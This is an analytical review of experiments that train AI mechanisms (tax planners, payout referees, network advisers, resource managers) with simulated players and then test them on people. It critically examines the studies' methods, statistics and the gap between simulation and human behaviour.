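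The team does not claim that winning a vote gives a mechanism the right to govern. They explicitly reject "AI government" and present Democratic AI as a way to develop policies, with elected representatives then deciding whether to adopt them. In the earlier version of the article, Koster and colleagues count the researchers' control over the list of rival mechanisms as a safeguard, because it keeps people involved in the design. Sætra and colleagues see that control as close to the problem itself. They fear a gradual shift of power towards the companies that have the data, computers and expertise, and describe the likely result as oligarchic. Whether developing and adopting policy would stay separate in practice depends on how well representatives could judge, and refuse, a proposal that came with evidence of its popularity.

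They could only judge a proposal they understood. Tacchetti and colleagues regard transparency as one source of a policy's legitimacy, and HCRM is more transparent than most deep-learning systems, since a legislator could read its map. The team achieved this by giving the network no memory. They do not compare HCRM with a version that can remember earlier rounds, so it is unclear how many votes, if any, HCRM lost by being simpler.

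## How closely must simulated players resemble people for a mechanism to work?

The team trained HCRM with virtual players that had learned from people playing under older rules, so nobody knew how people would respond to HCRM itself until the team tested it. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. Data collected under one policy can be a poor guide to behaviour under another, because people change what they do when the policy changes. The problem gets worse the more unusual the mechanism is, and researchers use a learning program because it may find an unusual one.

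Some researchers avoid old data by giving simulated players a goal and letting them work out how to respond to any rule. Others fit a formula to human play and rely on it in unfamiliar situations, or collect new data from people each time the mechanism changes. Four projects that used these approaches then tested their mechanisms with paid participants.

### Taxing self-interested workers

The AI Economist, the tax-setting agent mentioned earlier, trained with simulated workers that pursued only their own income and leisure. In *The AI Economist* (2020), a preprint by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues, four workers move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Each worker has a fixed skill that determines how many coins a house earns. A game has ten tax periods. The AI Economist sets marginal tax rates for seven income brackets at the start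 of each period, and the software collects the tax at the end and divides it equally among the workers.

The planner's goal is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is based on the Gini coefficient, reversed so that 1 means perfect equality. If the workers own 400 coins with an equality of 0.5, the planner scores 200. A tax that cut the total to 350 coins but raised equality to 0.7 would raise the score to 245.

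Simulated self-interested workers can learn to respond to any tax schedule, including one that no country has ever used. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, the journal version of the preprint, argue that their method therefore escapes the Lucas critique. They also defend the assumption that workers are rational, on the grounds that taxes involve high stakes and people face them repeatedly. Their method avoids relying on outdated data, but the planner can still choose the wrong taxes if real people have different goals or habits from the simulated workers.

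The planner and the workers learned at the same time. To keep training stable, the researchers first let the workers learn without taxes, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10 to 100 per cent. In the preprint's simulations, the planner scored 16 per cent higher than the next best system, which used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

marginal rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *α* × *e*)

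Here *G* is the weight that society gives to people above a certain income, *α* describes how incomes are distributed around that level, and *e* is the elasticity, or how strongly income responds to taxation. If *G* is 0.5 and *α* is 2, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a tax rate of 50 per cent, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 33 per cent. The right tax rate therefore depends on how people behave, even though the formula does not simulate them.

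For the test with people, the researchers recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and changed the game considerably. They removed trading because no interface they tried was usable enough. Moving and gathering no longer counted as labour, and the screen showed how many more houses a player could profitably build in the current tax period.

The researchers also had to change the taxes. They used one fixed schedule from the simulations instead of a planner that adjusted the rates during the game. The schedule, named "Camelback" for its shape, had high rates on middle incomes. People earned less than the simulated workers, so many would never have reached the upper brackets. The researchers therefore divided the income thresholds by three for every tax system, without changing the rates.

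Groups of four played under four systems in random order: no taxes, the 2018 US federal rates, the Saez rates and Camelback. Each participant received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10. The researchers excluded games with very low productivity, many of which had connection problems or inactive players. This left 51 games in the first batch and 60 in the second.

In the first batch, Camelback did about as well as the Saez rates on equality multiplied by productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. According to the preprint's main text, it also did better than the US federal rates, but the caption to the results calls the two "competitive", so that lead is doubtful. In the second batch, Camelback did significantly better than all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people who end with fewer coins.

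This is a modest success. Camelback's clearest win was on a measure that the planner had not been trained to improve, and the main text reports each measure for only one batch. The Saez rates were also a weaker baseline than they might have been, because the researchers took them from the simulation, where they reflected the elasticity of simulated workers. A schedule based on how these participants responded to taxes could have done better.

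The participants also blocked one another from resources and trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not done. The researchers think this may be partly because people could not trade, and so could not profit from buying what others had gathered. Camelback still worked reasonably well, perhaps because sharing tax revenue equally helps poorer players however they spend their time. The five main findings listed in the journal version all come from simulations, so the evidence that these taxes work on people comes from the preprint.

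### Players that learn while the mechanism waits

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) avoided the instability of joint learning by training in two nested loops, with the mechanism fixed while the players learned. They used the investment game but rewarded the mechanism for the players' earnings instead of their votes.

1. The program creates four simulated players, each giving a random fraction of its endowment.
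2. In the inner loop, they play a round under the current mechanism. Each player then adjusts its giving to earn more.
3. They do this for ten steps while the mechanism stays the same, and the program adds up the group's earnings.
4. In the outer loop, the program changes the mechanism's weights slightly to increase that sum. It calculates how the change would affect the first payouts, what the players would learn from them, and therefore what they would do in later steps.
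5. The program replaces the players with new random ones and starts again, 5,000 times in all.

Because the sum includes the early steps, a mechanism does better when players learn quickly that giving is profitable. Under the libertarian rule, every coin given returns 1.6, a profit of 0.6. With the settings in the paper, a simulated player with an endowment of 1 would then raise its giving by 6 percentage points per step. A player with an endowment of 0.3 would raise it by only 1.8 points per step, or 18 points over the whole game. A mechanism can speed up this learning by overpaying generous players, as HCRM did in equal groups.

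The team also trained mechanisms for twelve two-player games against a simulated player that was learning. The trained mechanism did as well as the best alternative in eleven of them. In the prisoner's dilemma it did significantly better than all the alternatives, including tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

In the human test, 236 groups of four played the investment game with endowments of 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Each group first played with an equal split, then for ten rounds under each of two mechanisms, matching the ten steps of the inner loop. Players earned more on average under the trained mechanism than under an equal split, a random split, or payouts proportional to either the number of coins or the fraction of their endowment they gave. Balaguer and colleagues conclude that the mechanism performed with people much as it had in simulation.

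The evidence for this is thin. The paper presents the human results as curves with standard errors, without stating the size of the differences or testing their significance. When people dropped out, the software made random choices for them. The researchers later removed these choices, which were 39 per cent of all responses, but that doesn't undo their effect on the people who stayed and reacted to them. If people were more likely to leave under a mechanism they disliked, the remaining data would also make that mechanism look better than it was.

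These simulated learners closely resemble the rational players whose mechanism underpaid the rich player and lost the vote to HCRM. Training on them may have worked better here because the mechanisms had different goals. A mechanism rewarded for total earnings loses most when the player with the most coins stops giving, and a simulated player that profits only slightly from giving is slow to learn to give. Training therefore gives the mechanism less incentive to offer the rich player a deal that simulated players would accept but people would refuse.

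### Advising a network

McKee and colleagues trained their network agent with bots whose formula they had fitted to human choices. After the first round, a bot's probability of cooperating is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*n* + *β*₃*r* + *θ*)))

where *s* is the number of neighbours, *n* is how many of them cooperated, *r* is the proportion who cooperated, and *θ* is the bot's own disposition, drawn at random. Four further probabilities determine whether it accepts a recommendation, depending on whether the agent proposes making or breaking a link and whether the other player cooperated. The bots remember nothing before the last round and ignore their own earnings.

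The main comparison involved 768 people in 48 groups of 16. Across all the groups, 69.5 per cent of players cooperated at the start.

| Source of recommendations | Groups | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| None, so links never change | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random choice | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule that clusters cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained agent | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose only under the trained agent, which did significantly better than each alternative (p < 0.001). Its policy was also unexpected. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to separate defectors from cooperators, to protect the cooperators and punish the defectors. The agent almost always recommended linking two cooperators and separating two defectors, but it was more lenient with pairs made up of a cooperator and a defector. It recommended 58 per cent of the possible new links between such players and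 advised breaking 50 per cent of the existing ones.

The agent was most lenient early in the game. In each of the first four rounds, it sent the average defector 1.4 recommendations to connect with a cooperator, compared with 0.9 in each of the last four. Cooperators ended up at the centre of the network with many neighbours, while defectors usually had only a few, nearly all of them cooperators. McKee and colleagues call this approach conciliatory, because the agent surrounds defectors with good examples instead of isolating them.

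Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators under this policy, so the players had no immediate financial reason to change their behaviour. An agent trained with self-interested players would probably not have found this approach, because a selfish player placed among cooperators would only have had more people to exploit. Both the fitted bots and real people became more cooperative when their neighbours cooperated. This is good evidence that the simulated players needed to share at least one human trait, but little else.

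McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple "encouragement" planner to check whether they had understood the agent's policy. It uses only the players' last choices and the round number, and recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 72.2 per cent of the time in the last. In 14 new groups, the planner increased cooperation about as much as the trained agent had. The trained agent had also created unusually dense networks, so the researchers tested two planners that produced many links regardless of who had cooperated. Cooperation fell under both, fastest in the densest networks.

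Shirado and Christakis had obtained a seemingly opposite result. The rise to 79.4 per cent came from bots that helped people cut links to defectors. When the bots instead offered people new links to cooperators, an approach they also called conciliatory, cooperation fell from 69.9 to 31.7 per cent. But these bots could only suggest adding links. Cooperating costs more with each extra neighbour, and Shirado and Christakis found that people with more neighbours were less likely to cooperate. The trained agent also suggested cutting links and kept defectors' neighbourhoods small.

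The final cooperation rates of 77.7 and 79.4 per cent don't show which method is better, because the earlier games lasted twice as many rounds and changed links differently. When McKee and colleagues tested a clustering rule based on the earlier work, cooperation declined over the game.

### Asking people again after every change

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) dealt with the circular problem more directly by collecting new human data as the mechanism changed. It started with a random mechanism in the investment game and repeated a cycle of four steps.

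1. New groups of four people play two ten-round games under the same mechanism and vote for the game they preferred.
2. The researchers train virtual players on all the data collected so far. One network imitates people's contributions and another predicts their votes.
3. They train the mechanism to win the virtual players' votes against a copy of itself.
4. They check in simulation whether the new version beats the earlier ones, and stop when there is no longer any meaningful improvement.

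Asking people to vote between two games run by identical mechanisms is still useful, because people contribute differently each time and so the games differ by chance. One game may reward a generous player well, while the other lets a free-rider profit. From many such votes, the network can learn what people like about a game, and the mechanism can learn to make it happen more often. The researchers didn't have to decide in advance what people value, whereas the voting formula for HCRM was based on the assumption that people care about payouts relative to their endowments.

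The mechanism stopped improving after seven cycles, which involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. Its final policy resembled HCRM's, including the low payouts to players who gave little of their endowment. In one situation, the poorer players had 8 coins each but gave only 2, and a rich player gave nothing. The mechanism paid the rich player 17 per cent of the fund after four cycles and about 6 per cent after seven. Balaguer and colleagues used 1,242 games to reach this policy, about a quarter of the number used for HCRM.

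In a final test with new participants, the mechanism won 54.3 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The result (p < 0.06) just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evidence of a lead is only suggestive. Tacchetti and colleagues later described the mechanism as more popular than strong baselines designed by people, but the paper reports a test against only this one. HCRM had won almost the same share against the same rule. Collecting new data in every cycle reduced the total amount of data needed and removed the need for a hand-picked rival, but there is no sign that it produced a more popular mechanism.

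The study provides some evidence that people's behaviour changed along with the mechanism. Virtual players trained on early data became worse at predicting what people did in later cycles. On the fourth set of data, virtual players from the second cycle had an error about 23 per cent higher than those from the fourth, and those from the third cycle had an error about 14 per cent higher. Some of this difference may have other causes, because the third-cycle players had learned from 169 groups instead of 118, and the fourth-cycle players had already seen the data they were predicting.

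Even this method leaves a gap at the end, because the researchers trained the mechanism for another 10,000 updates after collecting the last data. It also subjects people to unfinished mechanisms, the first of which is random. In a short game, this costs participants a few coins, but a government could not try out random taxes. Balaguer and colleagues suggest starting with a mechanism trained in simulation, and Tacchetti and colleagues suggest starting with one that would be ideal for rational players.

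### How much resemblance was enough?

| Project | Simulated players | Mechanism's goal | Main result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Economist* | Self-interested workers | Equality × productivity | Level with the Saez rates on this goal |
| *The Good Shepherd* | Self-interested learners | Players' earnings | Higher earnings than four simple rules, by an unstated amount |
| McKee and colleagues | Formula fitted to human choices | Players' earnings and good recommendations | 77.7% cooperation, against 61.2% for the best rival in the main comparison |
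| *HCMD-zero* | Imitations of people, updated seven times | Votes | 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule |

These results do not show which kind of simulated player is best, because the games and goals differed and some mechanisms faced stronger rivals than others. The network study has the most impressive results, but its agent may have had more room for improvement than one competing with the liberal egalitarian rule. The only direct comparison of simulated players within one game is the vote between HCRM and the rational-player mechanism.

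The comparison does support the more limited conclusion that simulated players can be crude as long as they respond realistically to whatever the mechanism relies on. In the network game, they needed to become more cooperative when surrounded by cooperators. In The Good Shepherd, it may have been enough that players gave more when giving became more profitable. Designing a mechanism to win votes requires knowing how badly it can treat a rich player before that player stops giving, and simulations with self-interested players produced the wrong answer. Virtual players can be highly accurate, as those in the common-pool study of Koster, Pîslar and colleagues were, but these four projects do not show that a good mechanism always requires such accuracy.

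Average accuracy can also be misleading because training optimizes the mechanism against the virtual players, including their flaws. If they react unrealistically in one rare situation, and this improves the mechanism's results, training will make that situation common. The danger is smaller when the mechanism has little power. The AI Economist could set only seven tax rates, and the network agent could only make suggestions. HCRM could divide the fund in any way, so it had more opportunities to exploit mistakes in its virtual players.

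A clearer answer would require training several mechanisms for the same game and goal, then having people play under all of them. One mechanism could learn from self-interested players, another from a fitted formula, a third from imitations of people, and a fourth from imitations updated with new data.

### People who try to influence the training

Participants in these experiments had no reason to think beyond their own session. Tacchetti and colleagues consider what might happen if people knew that their behaviour would be used to train a mechanism. If the same people had taken part in every cycle of HCMD-zero and understood how it worked, rich players could have refused to contribute whenever they received less than half of the fund. They would have lost money at first in the hope of getting a better deal later. The virtual players would have learned to refuse too, and the next mechanism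 would have had to offer rich players more.

One person among 1,656 would have had little influence, but an organised group might have had a lot. The study recruited new people for each cycle, so nobody could benefit from influencing the next version of the rules. A workplace or a tax system would lack that protection, because the same people live under each new version.

People can also exploit a finished mechanism. Economists can sometimes prove that a rule can't be exploited. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 can't gain by bidding £120, because the higher bid changes the result only if a rival bids between £100 and £120, and then the winner pays more than the painting is worth to them. Bidding less than £100 doesn't help either, since it doesn't lower the price and may lose them the painting.

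The learned mechanisms have no such proof. Tacchetti and colleagues think that someone could probably train an artificial participant to disrupt them, much as researchers have created images that fool computer vision systems. The AI Economist still outperformed its rivals in simulation when workers moved income between tax periods to pay less tax. But those simulated workers acted only to increase their earnings in the current game, not to influence what the planner learned. None of the four projects tested people who were trying to influence the training, so it is unknown how easily they could succeed.

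### When imitation reaches its limits

Virtual players can also fail without anyone trying to mislead them. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which few people wanted when hardly anyone else had one. A program that imitated those people would have predicted continued low demand. Once enough people owned telephones, demand jumped, though the people themselves had not changed. A new mechanism could similarly move a group into a pattern of behaviour missing from the data.

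The main alternative to imitation is to work out what people want and then calculate how they would pursue it under the new mechanism. But the same behaviour can fit several goals. One player who gives half of their coins might want to be fair, another might be testing how others respond, and a third might have misunderstood the game. These three players could react very differently to a rule that returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than half.

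Predictions outside the data sometimes work, as they did with McKee and colleagues' bots. The researchers fitted the bots' formula to groups without the trained agent. The agent then created quite different networks, but its policy still succeeded with people. A short formula may be safer in new situations than a large neural network, which can learn accidental patterns in its data, but one success is not enough to establish this.

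### Language models as substitute participants

Researchers don't need records of people playing a particular game to simulate it with a language model, because they can describe a new rule in words and ask the model to play. These simulations are also cheap. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with over 5,000 simulated GPT-4o bidders for less than $400.

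The researchers compared five language models with people in seven kinds of auction. They did not have the original human bids, so they reconstructed them from the averages and other statistics in published experiments. They then asked whether the models' errors matched people's in size and direction, and whether the same auctions were difficult for both.

The models did poorly on the first two questions. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, but most of the models that made errors bid too little. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku erred by bidding too much. The models' errors also rarely matched people's in size.

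The models did better at showing which auctions are difficult. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders must decide how far below their true value to bid. People's bids in these auctions differed from the theoretical ideal by an average of 24.8 per cent of the expected ideal bid, compared with 5.6 per cent in second-price auctions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made larger errors in first-price auctions. Across five formats, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's errors and people's was 0.60. If there are no ties, the two rankings agreed on which format was harder in eight of the ten possible pairs.

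Bidding well did not make a model a better substitute for people. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly in most settings, so its bids gave little indication of where people would struggle. The small model Llama-3-8B made many errors, but its ranking of the formats was roughly the reverse of the human one. Shah and colleagues recommend first checking that language models reproduce known human rankings, then using them to compare candidate mechanisms but not to predict the size or direction of people's errors.

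This would be useful for choosing which of several mechanisms to test with people, but it is not enough to train one by reinforcement learning. Training involves thousands of small changes, each of which may help some players and harm others. Judging whether a change is worthwhile requires an estimate of how much people will respond. The auctions that the models ranked correctly also differed from one another far more than successive versions of a mechanism do during training.

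For some questions, it may not matter if language models are more rational than people. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines bets on distant events, which tie up traders' money for a long time. This would discourage even a perfectly rational trader, so the paper argues that rational simulated traders are adequate for testing whether paying interest would help. It also describes conflicting evidence on how rational the models are. One 2025 study found smaller price bubbles in markets of language models than in human markets, while another that year found that the models' rationality was limited in similar ways to people's.

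*TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a tax planner based on a language model outperformed the Saez rates in simulation. The AI Economist also beat those rates in simulation, but the fixed schedule its researchers tested on people merely matched the Saez rates on the planner's own goal. A win in simulation is therefore a reason to run a test with people, but cannot replace one.

Matching human behaviour in well-known games does not show that a language model can predict how people would react to a new rule. The prediction-market paper cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4's behaviour in several classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, was statistically indistinguishable from that of randomly chosen people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also compares models with human data to find out where they could replace participants. Textbooks and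 articles have described these games and their results for decades, so a model could reproduce the human pattern from its training text. To test whether models can predict reactions to new rules, researchers could have them rank several new mechanisms and record the predictions before recruiting anyone to play.

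## Do people prefer the mechanism that earns them the most?

Researchers judged most of the mechanisms described so far by how well they met their training goal, such as winning votes or increasing cooperation or earnings. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to maximise players' earnings and also asked the players what they thought of it. In the main comparison, groups earned more under the agent than under a simple rule derived from an earlier version of it, but players rated the rule higher. It is less clear that they preferred the rule itself, because players under the rule had also received a better explanation.

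### A pool that players can exhaust

The game starts with a pool of 200 units, which the software calls flowers in a field. In every round, a "manager" (the mechanism) divides flowers among four players. It can hold some back, and it can give a player nothing. Each player keeps as many as they like, as coins, and returns the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent. If the pool holds *R* flowers, the manager hands out *E* and the players return *C*, the pool in the next round is

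*R* − *E* + 1.4*C*

up to a maximum of 200. A pool that falls to zero cannot recover.

Unlike in the investment game, what players keep in one round reduces what the manager can offer in the next. If the manager always hands out the whole pool of 200 flowers, the players must return about 143 in total to keep it at that size, which leaves 57, or about 14 each. A group that did this for 40 rounds would take home nearly 2,300 coins in total. If all four players kept everything in the first round, the group would take home 200 and the game would be over.

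The games lasted 40 rounds, but players did not know this. The team paid them for the coins they had kept up to a randomly chosen round and told them to play as if the game could end at any time.

### Equal shares and proportional shares

The hand-written mechanisms all used one formula. If *c* is what a player returned in the previous round and *C* is what the whole group returned, the player's next offer is

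offer = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *c*/*C*

The setting *w* is the weight on equal shares. When *w* is 1, everyone gets a quarter of the pool, and when *w* is 0, everyone gets a share in proportion to what they returned. Shares are always equal in the first round.

The study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), shows the results screen from one such opening round. Each player had received 50 flowers. One returned 14, another 28, and two returned nothing. The 42 returned flowers grew to 58.8. The table shows what each player would be offered next.

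| Player | Returned | Equal (*w* = 1) | Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | Proportional (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

Equal shares encourage players to free-ride. A returned flower becomes 1.4 flowers, but the player who returned it gets only a quarter of them, or 0.35, in the next round. Players 2 and 3 have kept 50 coins each and lose nothing relative to the others.

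Proportional shares remove this temptation. Unless the pool is full, each player's next offer is 1.4 times what they returned, much like the libertarian rule in the investment game. But players can only return flowers they have been offered, so a mistake is hard to undo. Players 2 and 3 get nothing, so they have nothing to return and can never rejoin. Other players are excluded more slowly. If a player keeps half of every offer, the offers shrink by 30 per cent a round, from 50 to 35 to 24.5, and fall below 1 in the twelfth round. Players can return only whole units, so this player is then excluded too. To keep the offers steady, the player would have to return about 71 per cent of each one.

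As players drop out, those who remain can refill the pool and divide it among fewer people. In the extreme case, one player receives all 200 flowers every round and has a strong incentive to look after them. Koster and colleagues quote an old maxim from resource economics, "the monopolist is the conservationist's best friend".

### The first experiment

The team trained the agent with virtual players that had learned from 537 recorded games. They then recruited 640 people in 160 groups and ran 40 groups under each of four mechanisms. They did not explain to anyone in this experiment how the manager worked.

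| Mechanism | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Trained agent | 65% | probably 55% | just over 0.2 |

The article does not make clear whether the 55 per cent is of all 40 games or only of the 26 that lasted. All 40 is more likely, because 22 out of 40 is exactly 55 per cent, while no whole number of games out of 26 gives that figure.

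Groups under the agent earned about 150 per cent more than groups under proportional shares, the best of the three baselines (p = 0.001). Earnings varied a great deal between groups. The published test statistic (z = 3.25) implies that a random group under the agent would have earned more than a random group under proportional shares about 71 per cent of the time. Earnings were also spread more evenly under the agent than under proportional shares (p < 0.01). The equal and mixed mechanisms had even lower Gini coefficients, but mainly because their players all earned little.

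Among games that lasted, groups that earned more under the agent also had more equal earnings (a correlation of −0.5 between earnings and inequality), even though the agent wasn't rewarded for equality. Under proportional shares, groups that earned more had less equal earnings (0.69). The ceiling on the pool probably explains the agent's result. In simulations reported in the preprint, a player left alone in the game tended to return more than was needed to refill the pool, and any growth beyond 200 is lost. When all four players were active under the agent, they returned close to the ideal share. The agent may therefore have got the most out of the game by keeping everyone in it.

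### Short exclusions and generous readmission

The agent punished free-riders only briefly. It often gave a player nothing for one to five rounds and then made a fairly large offer, which let the player start returning flowers again. Under proportional shares, a player who returns nothing is excluded forever. This resembles "grim trigger", a strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that never cooperates again after one defection. Koster and colleagues compare the agent to more forgiving strategies such as "generous tit-for-tat", which usually punishes a defection but sometimes lets one pass.

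The agent gave most of the flowers to players who were likely to return them when the pool was low, but shared much more evenly when it was nearly full. To check that the pool caused this change, the researchers misreported the pool's size to the agent in games with virtual players. The agent behaved much like the proportional mechanism when they reported a pool 90 per cent smaller than the real one, and shared more equally when they reported a larger one.

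Koster and colleagues also argue that the agent coaxed people into contributing. Under proportional shares, a player's offer depends entirely on what they returned in the previous round. The agent's offers were most closely related to what the player returned in the same round, after receiving the offer. The team takes this to suggest that generous offers led people to give more back. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody can return more than they were offered, and larger offers would produce larger returns even if people always gave back the same fraction.

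Unlike HCRM, the agent had a memory of the game so far. The memory seems to have made little difference, since a version without it performed only slightly worse. A rule that uses just the current pool and the last round's returns might therefore perform nearly as well.

### A rule with one adjustable number

The team tried to write such a rule. They kept the formula that mixes equal and proportional shares, but let the weight on equal shares rise with the pool:

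*w* = (*R*/200)^*k*

They tried about a hundred values of *k* on the virtual players and chose 22, which earned the players the most. With an exponent this high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full.

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002 | practically 0 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
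| 200 | 1 | 50 |

Koster and colleagues found that readmitting people earlier did not work well in simulation, because a small pool could provide too little for them to participate meaningfully again.

The rule excludes free-riders briefly, without recording who has misbehaved. For example, suppose the pool is full and everyone gets 50 flowers. One player keeps them all, and the other three return 40 each. The pool falls to 168, where *w* is about 0.02, so the free-rider's next offer is 0.9 of a flower. If the others again return four-fifths of what they get, the pool recovers to 187 and the free-rider is offered about 11. If the free-rider returns 8 of these, the pool is full again and everyone gets 50.

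The rule does not remove the temptation to free-ride. If the same player never returned anything and the other three carried on as before, the free-rider's offers would soon alternate between a few flowers and more than 30, averaging about 20. The free-rider would keep all of them, while the others would keep about 11 each. Free-riding would also earn more than cooperating, since each player can keep only about 14 when all four sustain a full pool. The rule therefore relies on most people not exploiting it, so testing it with real players is especially important.

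Sharing more equally in good times may not be the right principle for every common resource. The simulation study *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* also simplified its planner's policy to a mixture of simple rules. On networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the planner mostly used proportional shares and gave more weight to equal shares when local resources were low. Players in that game cannot cooperate at all once their own resources fall below a threshold, so it makes sense to protect them before they reach it.

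### More money under the agent, better ratings for the rule

In the second experiment, 40 groups played under each of three mechanisms: proportional shares, the simple rule and the original agent. The simple rule and the agent both earned players more than proportional shares did, with no significant difference between the two. The simple rule had the lowest inequality (p < 0.001 against each of the others). Simulations with the virtual players had predicted that it would perform about as well as the agent, although their training data included none from the simple rule.

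Next, the team used the data from all 990 games to train new virtual players and a new agent. They compared this agent with the simple rule in a third experiment, with 80 groups under each. Players earned more under the new agent (p < 0.05), but their earnings were less equal (p < 0.001). The test statistics suggest that the gain in earnings was modest and the loss of equality was larger. A randomly chosen group under the agent would have earned more than one under the simple rule about 61 per cent of the time, but would have had less equal earnings about 76 per cent of the time.

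After the second and third experiments, participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with eight statements about their manager, including "The manager's policy was fair" and "If I played again I would like to play with this manager again". They found the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play with it again. Koster and colleagues call the preference unequivocal and say it surprised them.

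A fourth experiment tested whether the new agent's results would last as people got used to it. Eighty groups each played three games in a row, half under the agent and half under proportional shares. The groups under the agent earned more in all three games, and their earnings rose from the first game to the third, while earnings under proportional shares fell. In extra instructions, the team told the groups under proportional shares that the field would last if everyone kept 29 per cent of each offer, but that a player who kept more might earn more than the others, which could have encouraged some people to try it. The experiment did not include the simple rule, so it is unknown whether players under that rule would have improved in the same way, or whether people would still have rated it above the agent after three games.

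### What the players knew

In the second and third experiments, unlike the first, the instructions described the manager. Players under the simple rule were told that when there were many flowers, the manager would tend to give some to everyone, "no matter how much or little they reinvested", and when there were few, it would favour those who had returned the most. Players under proportional shares received a similar description with an example.

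Players under the agent were told only its goal, which was to offer flowers so that all players would make as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues write that they deliberately made this message less informative. They had a good reason not to describe the policy in full, since they considered it hard to explain. But as a result, the ratings compare a rule that players had explained to them with an agent whose policy they were never told.

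The difference in explanations could by itself account for the ease-of-understanding rating, because one group had been told the policy and the other had not. It could also affect the fairness rating. A player who receives nothing under the simple rule knows that the field is low and that others returned more. Under the agent, a player who receives nothing has been told only that the manager's goal is for everyone to earn as much as possible, and may conclude that the manager is failing or treating them unfairly.

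The ratings of proportional shares in the second experiment could be a partial check, since those players also received a full explanation. If people rated that mechanism above the agent even though it earned them less and shared less equally, the explanation would probably be the reason. Koster and colleagues plot these ratings but do not discuss them in this way.

Being easy to explain is arguably a real advantage of a simple rule, so it is reasonable to keep explanation in the comparison. A government choosing between a rule it can explain and a network it cannot would want to know how people react to each in practice. But this comparison only supports the conclusion that people prefer an explained rule to an unexplained one. The agent could also have come with a better description. The article summarises its policy in a few sentences, and players could have read that the manager shares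 more evenly when the field is full and withholds flowers from free-riders for a few rounds.

### Nobody compared the two

Each participant in the second and third experiments played under one manager and rated only that one, whereas voters in the investment game had experienced two referees. The software assigned groups to managers at random, so the difference in average ratings is evidence about the two conditions. But no player chose between the simple rule and the agent.

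Players under the simple rule also could not know that another manager would have earned groups like theirs slightly more. Their ratings therefore don't show that they would give up money for a rule they understood. Someone who says they would like to play with a manager again may mean only that the game went well. As in the Overcooked studies, the players' stated preferences had no consequences.

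The team measured each group's total earnings, but individuals gave the ratings, so players who preferred the simple rule did not necessarily earn less under it. Suppose four players earn 520, 200, 180 and 100 coins under one mechanism, and 230 each under another. The first mechanism earns the group more, 1,000 coins against 920, but three of the four players are better off under the second. The simple rule produced more equal earnings, so something similar may have happened here on a smaller scale. If so, people could have rated the mechanisms entirely by their own earnings and still preferred the one with the lower total.

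Researchers can test this with the existing data by checking whether players with the same earnings still rated the two mechanisms differently. The earlier studies suggest different answers, since personal gain mattered most in the investment game's votes, but warmth mattered more than score in Coins.

The agents may also have treated people in ways that would seem unfair even with a good explanation. According to the preprint's supplement, they were more likely than the simple rule to exclude players who had just returned a sizeable amount. This may have helped raise the group's total in ways the players could not see, but to an excluded player it would look like punishment for cooperating.

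To separate these possibilities, researchers could test both the agent and the simple rule with two kinds of instructions, one stating only the goal and the other summarising the policy. If explanation matters most, ratings should vary with the instructions, and if people dislike how the agent behaves, they should rate it lower with either kind. Each group could then play under both mechanisms and choose one for a final paid game. Researchers could also offer a bonus for choosing the less popular mechanism, to measure how much money people would give up for the one they liked.

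### Earnings, equality or approval?

Researchers have to decide what to reward before they know how these measures will conflict. Tacchetti and colleagues list equality, total earnings and votes among the possible goals for a mechanism designer. In the common-pool game, rewarding total earnings was better for equality than one might expect, because total earnings depended on people staying in the game and returning flowers. In a game where one player could keep the pool full and take out as much as four players, readmitting the others would not have raised total earnings.

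Earnings can be equal simply because the pool has collapsed, so researchers who want equality would have to reward it together with earnings and decide how much weight to give each. In simulations reported in the preprint, increasing the new agent's penalty for unequal earnings reduced inequality but also reduced total earnings. Such simulations can show how much total earnings would fall under different weights, but they can't determine which weight researchers should choose.

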